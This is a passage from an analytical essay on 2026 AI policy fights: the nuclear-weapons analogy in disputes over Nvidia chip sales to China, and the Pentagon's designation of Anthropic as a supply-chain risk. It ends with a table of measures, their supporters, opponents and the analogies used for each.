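The nuclear comparison divided the industry most openly over sales to China. Around the turn of 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese customers its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 20 January Amodei said at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He added that it was like boasting that Boeing had made the casings (eWeek's *Davos 2026*, 2026). He was mocking the idea that America wins if China builds its AI on American hardware.

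Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Amodei was attacking a prospective shareholder, which suggests that he meant what he said. But his company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. He had publicly supported chip controls for at least a year before Davos, so the comparison expressed a position he already held.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the comparison in two ways. In a talk at Stanford, he said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family but wouldn't recommend an atomic bomb to anyone (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). By Gentner's rules this is the weaker answer, because it concerns how familiar and useful a single chip is, which tells us little about tens of thousands of them in a military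 data centre.

Huang gave a better answer when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium. He said that China can make chips itself and has plenty of electricity to run larger numbers of less efficient ones. If so, controlling the material no longer controls the capability. Patel cited estimates that China produces about a tenth as much computing power as America, and said that Huawei's chip has a third to a half of the H200's performance. American developers could therefore reach dangerous capabilities first and use their lead to fix vulnerable software.

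Patel also saw a tension between Huang's claims that China would do the same things without Nvidia's chips and that selling them would preserve America's lead. Huang answered that buyers take whatever they can get but prefer the better product. The two claims are consistent if Chinese chips are adequate but worse, but in that case each Nvidia chip still adds to what Chinese developers can do, which was Patel's main point. The disagreement is about how fast Chinese manufacturers will catch up, which people can study without comparing chips to uranium.

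Huang also complained that the controls sacrificed the chip industry "all for the benefit of one company". This repeats the accusation of regulatory capture, though his own company has a great deal to lose from the controls. He has put China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Some members of the administration share his view that a complete ban would strengthen China's own chipmakers. Beijing has also restricted purchases of some H200 products, so the number of chips reaching China does not depend on American policy alone.

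By December the coalition against sales had grown, for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang after reports that smugglers and foreign data centres were giving Chinese companies access to restricted chips. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke in his opening statement of a global race that America could not lose (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, objected to letting the Chinese military use American AI. Huang conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*), but he still opposed a complete ban.

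Scott wants to win the AI race, while Warren also wants to rein in AI development at home. They can support the same export limits, but they could split if Beijing offered inspections. The same offer could divide any alliance between people who want to win the race and people who want to control it.

### The Pentagon's claim to decide

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 16 February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was close to declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a penalty usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation would force military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic. An official also threatened to use the Defense Production Act,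 under which the government can compel companies to supply it (Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and the formal notice followed on 4 March. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University called the designation unprecedented for an American company.

The Takshashila Institution argues that Anthropic had helped make this possible. If AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than a company does. If that reasoning had caused the dispute, one would expect officials to have used it before they acted, but the arguments they are known to have made were different. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side, said the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over the use of technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).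 The Pentagon's spokesman said that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions (Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*). Neither argument depends on comparing AI to a nuclear weapon, since both would apply equally to a supplier of trucks.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes an ordinary procurement disagreement that the administration escalated. OpenAI's experience supports this. According to Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after Hegseth's announcement and claimed to have secured all the safety terms that Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI had also compared future AI to nuclear technology and asked for international inspectors, so the comparison can't explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic and hired OpenAI.

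The institution published its argument on 10 March, after the designation. The closest official statement, CIA director John Ratcliffe's remark about "digital nuclear weapons", came in late June, after the government had cut off two of Anthropic's models. Officials did not need the comparison to begin such controls, though they may since have found it useful for defending them.

The argument still deserves an answer in principle, because a company that calls its product as dangerous as a nuclear weapon can hardly insist that it alone should set the terms of use. But Congress brought atomic energy under federal control in 1946 through a law that gave the task to a civilian commission. That precedent supports legislation much better than it supports a threat in a contract negotiation. Amodei similarly argues in his June essay that neither governments nor companies can safely have complete control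 of AI. He suggests, for example, that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons.

Rejecting the analogy would not settle who should be in charge either. The Takshashila Institution cites the technology writer Ben Thompson, who thinks too many developers will build powerful AI for a few responsible stewards to contain it. He concludes that open-source development is ultimately safer, a view the Pentagon and Anthropic would both have reason to resist.

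### Which came first

In the last column, "before" means that people used the comparison before the sides formed. An early comparison may still have had no influence.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents | Analogy | Outcome | Framing before or after the alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Musk; Anthropic cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Ng | Electric motor; sandwich shops | Newsom vetoed it | Before for Ng, who had called AI the new electricity in 2017; no sign that it moved the companies |
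| State transparency laws, 2025–26 | Anthropic | OpenAI sought a substitute for California's rules | None prominent | All three legislatures passed them | Neither; the narrower demands explain the support |
| Voluntary access order, June 2026 | Trump; Amodei, as a first step | Many Democrats, who found it too weak | None prominent | In force, without compulsion | Neither |
| Compulsory testing with power to block | Amodei | Le Pogam; Westover and Sheffield, who found it inadequate; OpenAI's June plan omitted the power | Aircraft, cars and drugs | No federal law | Before; Amodei used it in 2023, but his demands changed while it did not |
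| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Critics of self-regulation | Bank supervisors, for Amodei's similar plan | Signed, but unenforceable | Before the accord by two weeks; the voluntary terms are a simpler explanation |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Amodei | A car approaching a cliff | Bill awaiting action | Probably after; its sponsors already distrusted the companies |
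| Limits on chip sales to China | Amodei, Scott, Warren | Huang, some Trump officials | Nuclear weapons; a race | H200 sales allowed in early 2026; tighter limits in November | After for Amodei and Huang; smuggling reports helped to widen the coalition |
| Military use for "all lawful purposes" | Hegseth, Michael | Anthropic | Nuclear weapons, from commentators | Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and hired OpenAI | After |
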